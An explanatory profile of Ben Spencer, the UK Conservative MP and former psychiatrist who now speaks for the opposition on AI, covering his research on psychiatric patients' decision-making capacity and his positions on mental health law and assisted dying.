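# Ben Spencer: from psychiatry and mental capacity research to opposition spokesman on science and AI

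## His career in outline, and what a shadow minister does

Ben Spencer is a British Conservative politician and former psychiatrist. He has been the MP for Runnymede and Weybridge, in Surrey, since 12 December 2019, and he now speaks for his party on artificial intelligence. The Conservatives are in opposition, so he holds no government office. His job is to question the minister responsible for AI and put the Conservative case on the subject. UK Parliament's *Dr Ben Spencer* gives his formal title as Shadow Minister (Cabinet Office). The government's AI minister works in the Cabinet Office.

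Spencer entered Parliament at the general election of December 2019, not in 2024 as some accounts say, and won the same seat again in July 2024. He therefore spent his first four and a half years as an MP on the government's side of the House and has been in opposition only since then.

### Training and hospital work

Spencer attended medical school in London, according to Runnymede and Weybridge Conservatives' *Dr Ben Spencer MP*, which does not name the school or give the year he qualified. He says on his website, Dr Ben Spencer MP, that he worked as a doctor in the National Health Service (NHS) for ten years before his election, which would put his first hospital job in about 2009. He may well have started earlier, because the usual route from medical school to a consultant's post in psychiatry takes at least eight years (two of general hospital work, then six of specialist training),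 and Spencer also held a research fellowship.

In his first Commons speech, given in February 2020 and reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Ben Spencer contributions to the Environment Act 2021*, Spencer recalled being on call at St Thomas's Hospital seven years earlier and looking across the Thames at Parliament. In June 2017 the *Southwark News* called him a junior doctor at the Maudsley Hospital, in a headline listed in an older version of Wikipedia's *Ben Spencer (politician)*. "Junior doctor" then covered every hospital doctor, however experienced, below the most senior grade of consultant. If the headline was right, he became a consultant during the two and a half years before he entered Parliament.

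His main hospitals were the Maudsley, a psychiatric hospital in south London, and King's College Hospital, a general hospital nearby. An undated profile on a politics website, *Spencer, Ben*, describes him as a consultant psychiatrist at both. He was still working at the Maudsley after he became an MP. The same profile cites the register in which MPs declare their outside interests, which showed him doing locum (temporary) work there in May 2020.

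He also has a master's in mental health law, in which he concentrated on "best interests", the standard that governs decisions made for people who cannot decide for themselves. His PhD was on decision-making capacity, the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time, which the law requires for valid consent. His website doesn't give a date or university for either degree.

Two other records indicate when and where Spencer did his PhD research. The Health Research Authority's *The DECIDE Study* lists him, with a King's College London email address, as the contact for a study of the ability of people in hospital with psychosis to decide about joining medical research. A doctoral fellowship from the National Institute for Health Research, the NHS's research funder, paid for the work, and the ethics committee gave its opinion on 13 May 2015. *Unwell in hospital but not incapable*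 (Spencer, Gergel and colleagues, 2018) presents the main results and gives his affiliations as King's College London and the NHS trust that runs the Maudsley. The doctoral research therefore dates from around 2015 to 2018, and King's very probably awarded the degree, though neither record gives the award itself or its date.

Before his election he also served on a working group of the psychiatrist Simon Wessely's independent review of the Mental Health Act. Spencer has said he went into politics partly because he thought a better legal framework could help thousands more patients than any one doctor could treat.

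### The two Acts

Both of his degrees bear on an old problem in psychiatry, that of when doctors may treat someone who has not consented. Two statutes deal with this in England and Wales. King's College London's *New study into decision-making capacity in patients admitted to psychiatric hospitals* (2008) contrasts one's focus on capacity with the other's focus on risk.

The Mental Health Act 1983 bases detention on risk, judged by how serious a person's mental disorder is and what might happen to them or to other people without admission. Under the procedure in force throughout Spencer's medical career, a specially trained professional, usually a social worker, applies for the detention on the recommendation of two doctors. The hospital can then hold the patient and treat the disorder, against the patient's will if necessary, even if the patient is able to weigh up the treatment.

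Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, the test is instead whether a person is able to make a particular decision. To have capacity, they must be able to understand the relevant information, retain it, use and weigh it, and communicate a choice. Someone who cannot do one of these things because of a disturbance of the mind or brain lacks capacity for that decision, and others must then make it in the person's best interests. Someone who can do all four may refuse treatment, even if doctors think the refusal is unwise.

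The two legal frameworks can apply to the same patient in the same week. A man with schizophrenia and cancer who has capacity for both treatment decisions can refuse chemotherapy, but if he is detained under the 1983 Act, his refusal of antipsychotic drugs may be overridden. Spencer thinks this is wrong and, in a speech included in Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Ben Spencer contributions to the Mental Health Act 2025*, called for the two frameworks to be merged.

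### Elections and offices

Spencer first stood for Parliament in June 2017, in Camberwell and Peckham, a safe Labour seat in the part of London where he worked. He came second to Harriet Harman, the sitting Labour MP, with 7,349 votes (12.8%), according to UK Parliament's *Ben Spencer Elections contested*.

Runnymede and Weybridge was a very different prospect. Its MP of 22 years, the former chancellor Philip Hammond, had lost the Conservative whip (his membership of the party in Parliament) in September 2019 and decided not to stand again. Spencer held the seat for the party that December with 29,262 votes, or 54.9%, and a majority of 18,270. In July 2024, when the Conservatives lost power, he held it with 18,442 votes, or 38.2%. UK Parliament's *Ben Spencer Elections won* puts the new majority at 7,627. The majority shrank because the Conservatives lost nearly 11,000 votes, and no single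 rival gained from that loss. The runners-up in the two elections polled almost the same number of votes, 10,992 and then 10,815.

He made his maiden speech on 26 February 2020, in a debate on the Environment Bill. Being an MP, he told the House, was "remarkably similar to being on call, but permanently". He also said that helping patients back into work or into decent housing had often done them more good than any medicine he could prescribe. Five days later he joined the Work and Pensions Committee. The posts he has held since then are these:

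| Post | Dates | Kind of post |
|---|---|---|
| Member, Work and Pensions Committee | 2 March 2020 to May 2024 | Cross-party committee of MPs |
| Member, Joint Committee on the Draft Mental Health Bill | From 11 July 2022 | Temporary committee of MPs and peers |
| Parliamentary private secretary to the Conservative Party chairman | From 3 October 2022 | Unpaid aide to a minister |
| Deputy chairman of the Conservative Party | 25 November 2023 to 5 July 2024 | Party post |
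| Shadow minister for mental health, prevention and public health | 19 July to 6 November 2024 | Opposition spokesman |
| Shadow minister for science, innovation and technology | 6 November 2024 to late summer 2026 | Opposition spokesman |
| Shadow minister (Cabinet Office), speaking on AI | From late summer 2026 | Opposition spokesman |

The start dates for the two committees come from *Ben Spencer*, a page on TheyWorkForYou, which tracks MPs' activity. Published accounts differ on two other entries.

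A parliamentary private secretary is an MP who keeps a minister informed of what colleagues think. The politics website's profile lists Spencer as taking up that role with Nadhim Zahawi in October 2022. But Jake Berry, then party chairman and a minister without portfolio, announced on Twitter on 3 October that Spencer was joining him. Berry lost the chairmanship later that month, when Rishi Sunak became prime minister and gave it to Zahawi. Spencer probably began with Berry and carried on with Zahawi.

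In November 2024 Spencer became shadow minister for science, innovation and technology as a whole, with AI as one part of the brief. Accounts that call him shadow minister for AI from that date confuse this brief with his later one. Beyond the Vote's *Ben Spencer* still listed him under the science title in April 2026. His brief changed in the late-summer reshuffle, after the government had broken up the science department, and by 8 September Parliament was listing him under the Cabinet Office.

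None of these posts was in government itself. The closest he came was serving as an aide to a minister. The deputy chairmanship, which covered campaigning and candidates with a remit for disability and diversity, was a job in the party organisation. He has therefore never run any part of a department, and his record consists of his statements, writing, questions and votes.

### How a shadow minister works

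The leader of the opposition appoints shadow ministers and can move or dismiss them at will. Parliament has no vote on these appointments. Sunak, who stayed on as leader for some months after losing the 2024 election, gave Spencer the health post. Kemi Badenoch succeeded Sunak that November and moved Spencer to science within days. The leader of the opposition and a few opposition whips receive an extra public salary, but shadow ministers receive no public salary beyond an MP's pay.

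Shadow posts mirror those in government. A shadow secretary of state sits in the shadow cabinet and faces the cabinet minister in charge of a department. Junior shadow ministers divide up the department's subjects and face its junior ministers. Spencer has always worked at this junior level. When a prime minister moves a subject between departments, the opposition normally rearranges its team to match, which is why Spencer, a spokesman on AI, has "Cabinet Office" in his title. His opposite number is Kanishka Narayan. In a letter to a Commons committee dated 23 September, Narayan (2026) signed as Minister of State for artificial intelligence and gave the Cabinet Office's address.

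Most of a shadow minister's work happens in the Commons, and question time is the best-known part. Departments take turns answering MPs' questions, each appearing every few weeks. Backbenchers (MPs who hold no post in the government or on the opposition's team) have to enter a ballot for a place on the list, but the Speaker routinely calls shadow ministers to ask questions at the dispatch box without a ballot. These exchanges are short, and a minister can usually get through one without revealing much.

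A shadow minister can also send in written questions, which the department must answer on the record. If something happens suddenly, he can ask the Speaker for an urgent question, and if the Speaker agrees, a minister must come to the chamber that day. When a minister makes a statement to the House, the opposition's spokesman sees the text shortly beforehand and replies first.

Work on bills is slower and more technical. At second reading, MPs debate a bill's principle, and the opposition's speakers open and close for their side. The bill then normally goes to a public bill committee, where perhaps seventeen MPs examine the text clause by clause. A junior shadow minister leads for the opposition there. He proposes amendments, presses the minister to explain what a phrase is supposed to mean, and chooses which points to push to a vote. He nearly always loses those votes, since the parties'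 numbers on the committee reflect their numbers in the House. But he can hope for a ministerial assurance on the record, or a later concession in which the government proposes its own version of an amendment it voted down.

Shadow ministers also speak in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber. Parallel Parliament's *Ben Spencer debates involving the Department of Health and Social Care* explains that a government minister gives the final speech there and that MPs cannot vote on the subject debated. Spencer spoke there in a debate on mental health support on 10 October 2024, during his few months as a shadow health minister. He began by declaring that he was a former consultant psychiatrist.

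A shadow minister has no power to carry out a policy. He has no civil servants or budget, and he cannot make regulations or give instructions to a public body. He also has no general right to see official papers, so he often has to argue about a decision without seeing the advice behind it. His own staff is tiny compared with a department's. By convention, he stays off the select committees, the cross-party bodies that question ministers and officials at length and publish reports. Spencer served his four years on the Work and Pensions Committee while he was outside the front bench.

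The role also limits what he can say. Shadow ministers normally keep to the party's agreed position, and one who votes against it can expect to resign or be sacked. As a backbencher, Spencer used the greater freedom he had. In 2020 he voted for England's second Covid lockdown but also sat on the steering committee of the Covid Recovery Group, a group of Conservative MPs sceptical of lockdowns. During the row over gatherings in Downing Street under Covid rules, he said publicly that Boris Johnson's position would be untenable if Johnson had intentionally misled Parliament.

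When Spencer speaks on AI from the front bench, he is stating Conservative policy. He may have helped to shape that policy and may fully agree with it, but the speech alone doesn't show either. His personal views are easier to find in what he published as a doctor, in what he said before July 2024, and in free votes, where parties let MPs decide for themselves. Assisted dying was a free vote. When he spoke against the Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill, he introduced himself as a former consultant psychiatrist with a PhD in decision-making capacity, in a passage reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions*.

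## His research on the ability of psychiatric patients to make decisions

Spencer has studied whether people ill enough to be in a psychiatric hospital can still give valid consent, and whether that depends on what they are consenting to. A doctor who misjudges a patient's capacity may leave a very ill person to live with a choice they were in no state to make, or take a decision away from someone able to make it. In medical research, if ethics committees and ward staff assume that in-patients with schizophrenia cannot consent, researchers will mostly recruit people well enough to live at home, and will learn less about the sickest.

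### The legal test and the interviews

The Mental Capacity Act presumes that a person has capacity unless an assessor shows that, because of a disturbance of the mind or brain, the person cannot understand, retain, or use or weigh the relevant information, or cannot communicate a decision. The assessor must first take all practicable steps to help the person decide.

Suppose a doctor offers a woman with psychosis an antipsychotic drug. She needs to understand what the drug is for and what side effects it may have, and remember this long enough to choose. She also has to apply it to her own case, which is often the hard part. She might repeat everything the doctor told her and still be unable to weigh it because she is certain that the tablets are poison. She would then lack capacity for that decision only. She may still be able to decide about having a tooth out, so the assessor has to assess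 that decision separately.

Before he began his doctoral project, Spencer found that hospital staff often recorded this test badly. In *Capacity in vacuo* (2017), Spencer, Wilson and colleagues reviewed the notes of the psychiatric team at King's College Hospital for three separate months between November 2011 and July 2013, and found 72 assessments of capacity among 949 referrals. Ten of these documented the full legal criteria, and 38 mentioned none of the four abilities. Spencer tried to improve the team's record-keeping with briefings, weekly emails and posters, but it was no better five months later. Staff may have considered more than they wrote down.

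Researchers usually measure capacity with two structured interviews from the United States, the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tools, one for treatment and one for clinical research. The interviewer explains the decision, asks the patient about it, and scores the answers on four scales that follow American law. Understanding and expressing a choice closely match abilities in the English Act. Appreciation (seeing how the information applies to oneself) and reasoning together cover roughly what the Act calls using or weighing. The treatment interview has up to 6 points for understanding, 4 for appreciation, 8 for reasoning and 2 for expressing a choice, while the research interview has up to 26 for understanding (Morena, Lippi and colleagues, *Capacity to Consent in Healthcare*, 2024). The research interview has more points for understanding because a study's purpose, procedures and risks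 take more explaining.

But neither interview has a pass mark, and a doctor needs a yes or no answer. Researchers who set their own pass marks can get very different results. In one American study, 92%, 81% or 43% of the same patients had adequate capacity to consent to research, depending on which of three cut-offs the investigators used.

Spencer's group therefore added an "expert judgement", in which the interviewer uses the MacArthur questions as a guide and then decides under the Act's criteria whether the patient has capacity. *Diversity or disarray?* (Spencer, Shields and colleagues, 2017) illustrates a further reason for this with a patient who is convinced that joining a study will cure all illness. This patient may lose only a few points for appreciation and reasoning but plainly lacks capacity to join. Such a judgement depends on the person making it, but on the research interview,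 at least, the group's raters agreed well, with a kappa of 0.8 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

### What earlier studies had found

*Diversity or disarray?* is a systematic review of capacity in schizophrenia and related psychoses. Spencer searched three medical databases in February 2015. The group narrowed 11,658 references to 682 for full reading, and then to 40 studies. A second clinician independently checked all 682.

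Later writers quote the review's finding that 48% of patients had capacity. *A meta-review of literature reviews assessing the capacity of patients* (Calcedo-Barba, Fructuoso and colleagues, 2020) gives it as 48% of people, with a range of 26% to 67%. But the figure covers only in-patients deciding about their own psychiatric admission or treatment, and it pools a handful of studies, three of them British. The 95% confidence interval runs from 29% to 66%, and the studies' results varied so much that the average doesn't mean much. The group had too little comparable data to pool results on decisions about joining research.

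The review's findings on symptoms influenced Spencer's next study more. Insight, a patient's recognition that they are ill and need treatment, was closely associated with capacity to decide on treatment, but much less so with capacity to decide on research. Memory, attention and other cognitive abilities mattered more for research decisions than for treatment decisions. Spencer and colleagues suggested that research decisions might be harder, or that patients might already know a good deal about their treatment after years of talking to doctors, whereas a study is new to them.

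The underlying evidence was poor. Half the studies had fewer than 38 participants, and many had excluded severely ill people, the group of most interest. The group drew up its own checklist for bias and found a critical risk of it in most of the studies, but left that assessment out of the published paper because they wanted to give an overview of the field. Nobody had tested the same patients on decisions about both treatment and research, and pooling the studies could not make up for that. If one team finds that 60% of its patients have capacity to decide about research and another finds that 40% have capacity to decide about treatment, the gap may be due to differences in the decisions, the patients or the interviewers.

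### Two decisions, the same patients

Spencer and colleagues designed the 2018 study to fill that gap. They recruited 84 people from eight wards of the south London trust that runs the Maudsley, approaching them as soon as possible after their first 24 hours in hospital. All had schizophrenia or a related psychosis. The researchers excluded people with bipolar disorder or psychotic depression because extreme moods can affect decisions in their own ways. Three quarters of the participants were formally detained at the time. Spencer conducted all the interviews himself.

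He asked each patient about two real decisions. One was about their admission and treatment, with details drawn from their notes and clinical team. The other was whether to join the NIHR BioResource, a biobank that stores blood or saliva, links it to medical records and may contact people again for later studies. The group chose the biobank because joining would not benefit the patient's health, whereas a decision about a drug trial would have overlapped with the decision about treatment.

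Some patients might have lacked the capacity to consent to the study's interview about capacity, and excluding them would have distorted the result. English law allows researchers to consult someone on such a patient's behalf, and the team did this for three people, one of whom later regained capacity.

Of the 84 patients, 51% had capacity to decide about the biobank, while 31% had capacity to decide about their treatment. The comparison between the two covers 80 patients, presumably because four did not complete the treatment assessment. The paper reports that 59 patients had both capacities or lacked both, 18 had capacity only for research, and 3 had it only for treatment. The published 31% implies that 22 of the 59 had both capacities and 37 had neither.

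| | Capacity for treatment | No capacity for treatment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity for research | 22 | 18 | 40 |
| No capacity for research | 3 | 37 | 40 |
| Total | 25 | 55 | 80 |

Only the 21 patients who passed one test and failed the other help show which decision is harder, since the remaining 59 passed both or failed both. Of the 21, 18 had capacity only for research and 3 only for treatment, which accounts for the whole difference between the 40 patients with capacity for research and the 25 with capacity for treatment. If the two decisions were equally demanding, the 21 should divide about evenly, and a split at least as lopsided as 18 to 3 would come up by chance about once in 670 tries.

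The table also shows that inferring one capacity from the other would be misleading. Of the 55 people unable to decide about treatment, 18, or a third, could make a valid decision about the biobank. A researcher who turned away all 55 would have excluded them.

The three patients who showed the opposite pattern, able to decide about treatment but not about research, seem to contradict common sense. Two of them had thought disorder, in which the connections between successive thoughts break down, and they could not take in an unfamiliar study. But they already knew about their treatment, and that knowledge enabled them to make a decision about it. This supports the review's suggestion that research decisions are hard because of their novelty, although two patients are too few to settle it.

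The results on symptoms are consistent with this. They are reported as odds ratios, the factor by which the odds of lacking capacity multiply with each step up a symptom scale (usually one standard deviation). Thought disorder had the strongest association with lacking capacity for research, with an odds ratio of 5.72 and an interval of 2.01 to 16.31. Patients who did badly at recalling a short story were also more likely to lack capacity for research. Lack of insight had by far the strongest association with lacking capacity for treatment, with an odds ratio of 26.34. Delusions, unlike hallucinations, were associated with lacking both capacities. All four patients with delusional disorder, whose thinking is often orderly outside the delusion, could decide about the biobank, but none could decide about treatment.

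Spencer and colleagues found that detained patients were more likely than voluntary ones to lack the capacity to make decisions about treatment. They found no such link for decisions about taking part in research, and concluded that psychiatric wards should not be a "no-go area" for recruitment.

### How much weight the results can bear

Students at University College London reviewed the study in *Decision-making capacity of inpatients with schizophrenia*, published by the National Elf Service, a website that summarises mental health research. They called the sample "exceptionally small" and wanted the study replicated before researchers changed their practice. The sample is small, but it is more than twice the median sample size in the 2017 review and was large enough to show the difference between the two decisions.

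Their complaint about missing data is more serious. More than 70% of participants missed at least one of the cognitive tests, often because they were tired of being assessed. To compare symptoms fairly, the group used only patients with complete data on the chosen measures. The published percentages imply that this subset had 46 people, so the odds ratios of 5.72 and 26.34 come from little more than half the sample. In the full sample, the contrast between the symptoms is less clear. Thought disorder was also associated with lacking capacity for treatment (odds ratio 2.12), and poor insight with lacking capacity for research (2.76).

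The confidence interval for insight runs from 3.60 to 192.66. If the proportions in the subset resembled those in the whole sample, only about 14 of the 46 patients had capacity for treatment, and reclassifying one or two of them would change the estimate greatly. The data support the direction of the effect but give almost no information about its size, so the estimate of 26 is too imprecise to quote as a measurement. The bottom of the interval is about level with the odds ratio for delusions, 3.67, so even the ranking of insight above delusions is less secure than the point estimates suggest.

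The interviews took more than 90 minutes, and the team could not approach many patients because of a risk of violence or sexual disinhibition. Those who took part had few of the symptoms, such as apathy and withdrawal, that would keep someone from volunteering. The 51% therefore describes willing participants, and the share among all in-patients with psychosis may well be lower. The team replies that willing participants are the people whose consent a researcher needs to know about, which is a fair point about recruitment. Selection is less of a concern for the 18 against 3, because each patient serves as their own comparison.

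A deeper problem is that the ratings of insight and appreciation may partly measure the same thing. Patients lack insight if they do not accept that they are ill or need treatment. In the treatment interview, patients are told their diagnosis and asked how it applies to them, so those who deny being ill will tend to score badly for appreciation too. Spencer did all the interviewing, and his impression of a patient could have influenced both ratings. According to the 2017 review, appreciation arguably includes insight. Insight mattered less for the biobank decision, but the group had picked a decision that shouldn't require insight, so this result doesn't show whether poor insight impairs treatment decisions or the two measures overlap.

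An assessor may treat refusal itself as a sign of poor insight, and therefore of incapacity. The King's audit gives some reason to worry that this happens, since staff found capacity in 26 of the 32 patients who agreed with the proposed care, but in only 10 of the 40 who objected, could not express a choice or had no view on record. Spencer and his colleagues thought clinicians appeared to be judging the outcome of the decision, although the law requires them to judge the patient's ability to make it. They also pointed out that other doctors tended to ask for a second opinion when a patient who might be mentally disordered refused something important, so a high rate of incapacity among those who refused was to be expected.

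Insight and capacity overlap only partly. Marcó-García, Ariyo and colleagues (2024), in *Decision making capacity for treatment in psychiatric inpatients*, reviewed 20 studies and found that poor insight strongly and consistently predicted incapacity, except in patients with depression, for whom it was a poor guide. Someone with severe depression may know that they are ill and still be unable to weigh up a future they cannot imagine. In psychosis, however, insight and capacity are so closely linked that Spencer's odds ratio cannot show how far losing one causes the loss of the other.

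### Later evidence

The closest thing to a repeat of the 2018 study is a French one by Raffard, Bayard and colleagues (2023), *Cross-sectional study on the dissociation of decision-making capacity for antipsychotic treatment*. They tested 27 people with schizophrenia in Montpellier on two medical decisions, whether to take antipsychotics and whether to have a Covid-19 vaccine, and scored each MacArthur scale separately. Among patients who fell short on understanding, appreciation or reasoning for antipsychotics, between 33% and 38% did well enough on the same scale for the vaccine. That is close to Spencer's 18 out of 55 (33%), despite the different country and pair of decisions.

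The study by Raffard and colleagues supports Spencer's findings less strongly than the match between their results suggests. Its patients were outpatients, and it counted anyone scoring 75% or less of the maximum on a scale as having diminished capacity. This strict cut-off helps to explain why more than three quarters had diminished capacity to decide about antipsychotics. Better cognitive scores went with better understanding of the vaccine, in line with Spencer's results for research, but the link between insight and the antipsychotic decision did not reach statistical significance. Raffard and colleagues also found no significant association between capacity for the two decisions and took this as a sign that the capacities are separate. But a test on 27 patients could easily miss a real association, and capacity can be specific to a decision even if the results for two decisions are associated.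 Spencer's larger sample shows a strong association, since 22 of the 25 patients with capacity for treatment also had it for research.

In the 2024 meta-analysis, Marcó-García and colleagues found that between 25% and 43% of patients lacked capacity when researchers asked about a single treatment decision, and 69% when the assessment combined two decisions. Gareth Owen, who worked with Spencer on the 2017 and 2018 papers, also co-wrote this one. The 69% figure is Spencer's own result, because his interview treated admission and treatment as one question. Some of the gap between his 51% and 31% may therefore come from comparing a double question with a single one. It is hard to know how much, since his patients were also unusually ill. *The capacity of schizophrenia and bipolar disorder individuals to make autonomous decisions*, a scoping review from 2020, cites an earlier study of 112 in-patients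 in which 56% could decide about treatment, including about 90% of the voluntary patients.

The 51% figure also does not apply to every kind of research. Giving a blood sample to a biobank is a low-risk decision that has little to do with the patient's illness. The 2018 study deliberately avoided decisions such as joining a trial of a new antipsychotic, which would require patients to think about their own diagnosis. Insight might then matter as much as it does for treatment.

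It also left out bipolar disorder. Morena and colleagues pooled six studies that compared 189 people with bipolar disorder and 324 with schizophrenia or related conditions, and found only one small difference, in appreciation. Four of the six studies recruited outpatients, so we can infer little from this about people in the middle of a manic episode, but it does suggest that a diagnosis alone is a poor guide to capacity. *No research for the decisionally-impaired mentally ill*, a 2020 article about Montenegro, makes a similar case, citing Spencer's result against the assumption that mentally ill people cannot consent to research.

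According to the Health Research Authority, Spencer's doctoral project also planned to ask patients and their families what they thought of the rules on research, design a way of helping people decide, and write guidance for ethics committees. Neither the 2017 review nor the 2018 study reports on that work, though his thesis may. The 2018 paper does recommend tools to help patients understand a study before they choose, which makes sense if unfamiliar information is the main obstacle.

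Other researchers have since tried to restore capacity for treatment decisions, where the obstacles are different. In *Accelerating the development of a psychological intervention to restore treatment decision-making capacity*, Hutton, Taylor and colleagues (2025) gave people with psychosis six sessions of therapy for self-stigma, low self-esteem or jumping to conclusions. They compared them with patients who had six sessions exploring why they found decisions hard. Each of the three therapies was assessed on scales for understanding, reasoning and appreciation. Only one of the nine comparisons had a confidence interval that excluded zero, showing a marked improvement in appreciation among patients who worked on jumping to conclusions. With 57 participants across three small trials, that result could still be due to chance. The pilot was designed to test whether a full trial was feasible,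 and the team concluded that it was.

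## Mental health law and mental capacity in his work as an MP

Spencer says that as a psychiatrist he used the Mental Health Act 1983 "countless times" to assess patients and treat them without their consent. As an MP, he has argued that doctors should no longer be able to use it to detain people for their own good if those people have the capacity to refuse.

### From the Wessely review to the draft bill

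Ministers commissioned Simon Wessely's review because detentions were rising and detention rates differed between racial groups. The review concluded that the Mental Health Act went too far in removing patients' autonomy, a minister told MPs in a June 2021 debate (Parallel Parliament, *Reform of the Mental Health Act*, 2021). Spencer's working group dealt with tribunals, the independent panels that decide whether a detained patient should go free.

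The government published its proposals in January 2021 and consulted on them until 21 April, according to Laing (2021). The main proposals changed little in later versions. Doctors would need stronger grounds to detain someone. Patients would choose a "nominated person" to look after their interests, a role that the 1983 Act gives to a "nearest relative". Detentions would come up for review more often, and wishes that a patient had recorded while well would count for more. Hospitals could no longer hold people for long periods solely because of autism or a learning disability.

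Spencer submitted his response on the last day of the consultation and announced it in an article on his website, "Reforming the Mental Health Act". He welcomed the proposals but wanted more autonomy for patients, and the same respect for the rights of people with mental illness as for those with physical illness. He also wanted more equal treatment of civil patients and forensic patients, who come to hospital through the criminal justice system. He suggested changes on three further points: the choice of a nominated person by patients under 16, the treatment of people with autism or a learning disability, and community treatment orders, which let patients leave hospital but allow doctors to recall them. The article only lists these three points, and his reasoning is in the response itself.

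A draft bill followed in 2022, and Spencer sat on the joint committee of MPs and peers that examined it. His fellow Conservative Dan Poulter presented the committee's report to the Commons on 26 January 2023, in an exchange reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Draft Mental Health Bill 2022* (2023). The committee had found the evidence for community treatment orders weak and wanted to end their use for civil patients. It left the larger job of "fusion", merging mental health law with mental capacity law, to a future government. Poulter said that Spencer had been "a great advocate" of fusion throughout. Spencer asked only whether the bill was the start of continuous reform, and Poulter agreed that it was.

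His personal part in the Work and Pensions Committee is much harder to trace. Select committees publish reports in the name of all their members, so the reports from his four years there do not show which recommendations he pressed for, and his views on disability benefits cannot be inferred from his medical career. He spent some months as shadow minister for mental health, prevention and public health after the draft bill was published, but Badenoch moved him to science in November 2024, the month the new Labour government introduced its Mental Health Bill. He therefore never led for his party on the reform he knew best.

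### Capacity or risk

When the bill reached the Commons on 19 May 2025, Spencer spoke in support of it but called it "a missed opportunity". His speech, on the Parallel Parliament page about the Mental Health Act 2025, is his fullest statement of what the law should be. In the long run he wants fusion, in which capacity and best interests would govern treatment without consent for both mental and physical illness. For this bill he sought a smaller change, requiring that a patient lack capacity before doctors could detain them purely for their own health or safety. Risk to other people would still be enough to justify detention.

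Suppose two women with the same illness have capacity and refuse to go into hospital. One is neglecting herself and the other has threatened a neighbour. A hospital may be able to detain both under the 1983 Act, but under Spencer's rule it could detain only the woman who made the threat.

His reason is that the present law applies to people whose decision-making is intact. In his 2018 study, about a quarter of the patients (roughly 21) were in hospital voluntarily, but 25 had capacity to decide about their treatment, so at least a few of the detained patients must have had capacity. The study doesn't show how many of these detained patients were in hospital for their own sake and how many because they were a danger to others.

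Spencer told MPs that detention is a form of treatment, and that if he became too ill to consider his own care, he would want doctors to use the Act quickly. Someone who lacks capacity because of psychosis would not lose any protection under his rule.

The case for keeping risk as the test rests largely on patients whose capacity is hard to judge. A severely depressed man may explain his options clearly and still intend to kill himself. If he passed a capacity test, doctors would have to let him leave, and he could die because of an assessor's mistake. Spencer's own audit at King's College Hospital is awkward for him, since staff seemed to judge capacity partly by whether the patient agreed with them. If psychiatrists did the same under his rule, they might record that the people they wanted to detain lacked capacity, and the new safeguard would change little.

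Sojan Joseph, a Labour MP and former mental health nurse, also objected in the debate, arguing that a merger was unnecessary because a separate procedure, the deprivation of liberty safeguards, already covers people who lack capacity and need care somewhere less secure than a locked ward. Spencer replied that those safeguards were "clearly a substantial mess". That criticism is fair, but it doesn't show whether merging the two Acts would produce a less messy system.

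His exception for harm to others also leaves part of the old inequality in place. A dangerous person with capacity could still be detained before committing any crime if they had a mental disorder, but generally not if they didn't. Spencer accepts the risk of harm to others as a reason to override autonomy. People who support fusion because they want the law to treat mental and physical illness alike may well find this exception the weakest part of his scheme.

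### His other objections to the bill

Spencer disagreed most openly with other MPs about autism and learning disability. Under the bill, neither condition would be grounds for detention for longer-term treatment, so people with either could be held for at most 28 days unless they also had another mental disorder. He asked why Parliament should single out these conditions and not, say, brain injury. He preferred a stronger "treatability" test for every patient, based on whether treatment could help. He predicted that hospitals would get round the limit by detaining people for anxiety related to their autism or by using capacity law. He also thought prosecutions might rise because the limit did not apply to forensic patients. The joint committee had suggested letting a tribunal authorise a longer stay in advance.

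Jen Craft, a Labour MP who chairs the all-party group on learning disability, answered that noise, strong lighting and a broken routine can make a ward unbearable for these patients in particular. At the end of January 2025, she said, 2,065 of the people in locked mental health units were autistic or had a learning disability, with an average stay of nearly five years. Those figures are strong evidence that the old law was failing them, but they don't show whether Spencer is right about where the same people will end up if the community services they need don't exist.

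Spencer returned to a worry from 2021 about nominated persons. Because a nominated person can discharge a patient from detention, a detained teenager could take that power from the parent who would be looking after them at home and give it to a friend. Spencer wanted the role to go to someone with parental responsibility for under-16s, unless there was a good reason against it. He also asked for a clear power to hold patients in A&E while they wait for an assessment, which doctors now do through a messy use of the Mental Capacity Act. He was uneasy about a new power to deprive some forensic patients of their liberty after they leave hospital. He thought MPs had talked too little about people with schizophrenia and other psychoses, who he believed would make up most of those detained for long periods and who are often too ill to speak up for themselves.

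Parliament passed the bill that autumn as the Mental Health Act 2025. It amends the 1983 Act, and ministers planned to phase in the changes over about ten years. Doctors will still be able to override a detained patient who has capacity and refuses medication, but it will be harder to do so. The change Spencer most wanted was to make lack of capacity a condition of detention, and the Act does not do this.

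### Assisted dying

In 2024, the Labour MP Kim Leadbeater introduced the Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill. Under the bill, adults in England and Wales with less than six months to live could ask for help to end their lives only if they had the capacity to make that decision, as defined by the Mental Capacity Act. Two doctors and an expert panel had to approve each request. A doctor who doubted the person's capacity had to refer them to a psychiatrist or someone else experienced in assessing it, according to the law firm Bevan Brittan.

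Spencer opposed the bill from the start:

| Date | Stage | What Spencer did | Vote on the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 November 2024 | Second reading | Spoke against; voted No | Passed, 330 to 275 |
| February 2025 | Committee | Not a member; another MP spoke for his amendment | None |
| 16 May 2025 | Report, first day | Spoke for five amendments of his own | None |
| 13 June 2025 | Report, second day | Spoke | None |
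| 20 June 2025 | Third reading | Spoke against; voted No | Passed, 314 to 291 |

His first speech on the Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill, reproduced on the website UKPOL (Spencer, 2024), was partly about procedure. He and colleagues from other parties had tabled an amendment calling for an independent review and a consultation before Parliament voted, but the Speaker did not select it (Hansard, 2024). Spencer said that Parliament could make a law on assisted dying that dealt with his concerns, but that MPs were voting on this particular bill and how it would work. He therefore did not rule out assisted dying in principle, at least in that speech.

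He then said that capacity assessments could not do everything MPs expected of them. People often make decisions for the sake of their families, and wanting to save their children trouble or money does not mean they lack capacity. He gave the example of an elderly woman in a care home who has mild cognitive impairment and is easily influenced but still has capacity, so a competent assessor would find that she had it.

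In a May 2025 speech recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill* (2025), he agreed that the bill should use the Mental Capacity Act's test but pointed out that doctors had no case law or guidance on applying it to a decision to end one's life. One of his amendments listed the minimum that a person would have to understand, including the treatments available and what would happen if they did nothing. Another would have brought in a psychiatrist at the start, because depression and personality disorder can affect capacity in ways that are easy to miss. Two more dealt with palliative care, because he thought a person without access to good care had no real choice.

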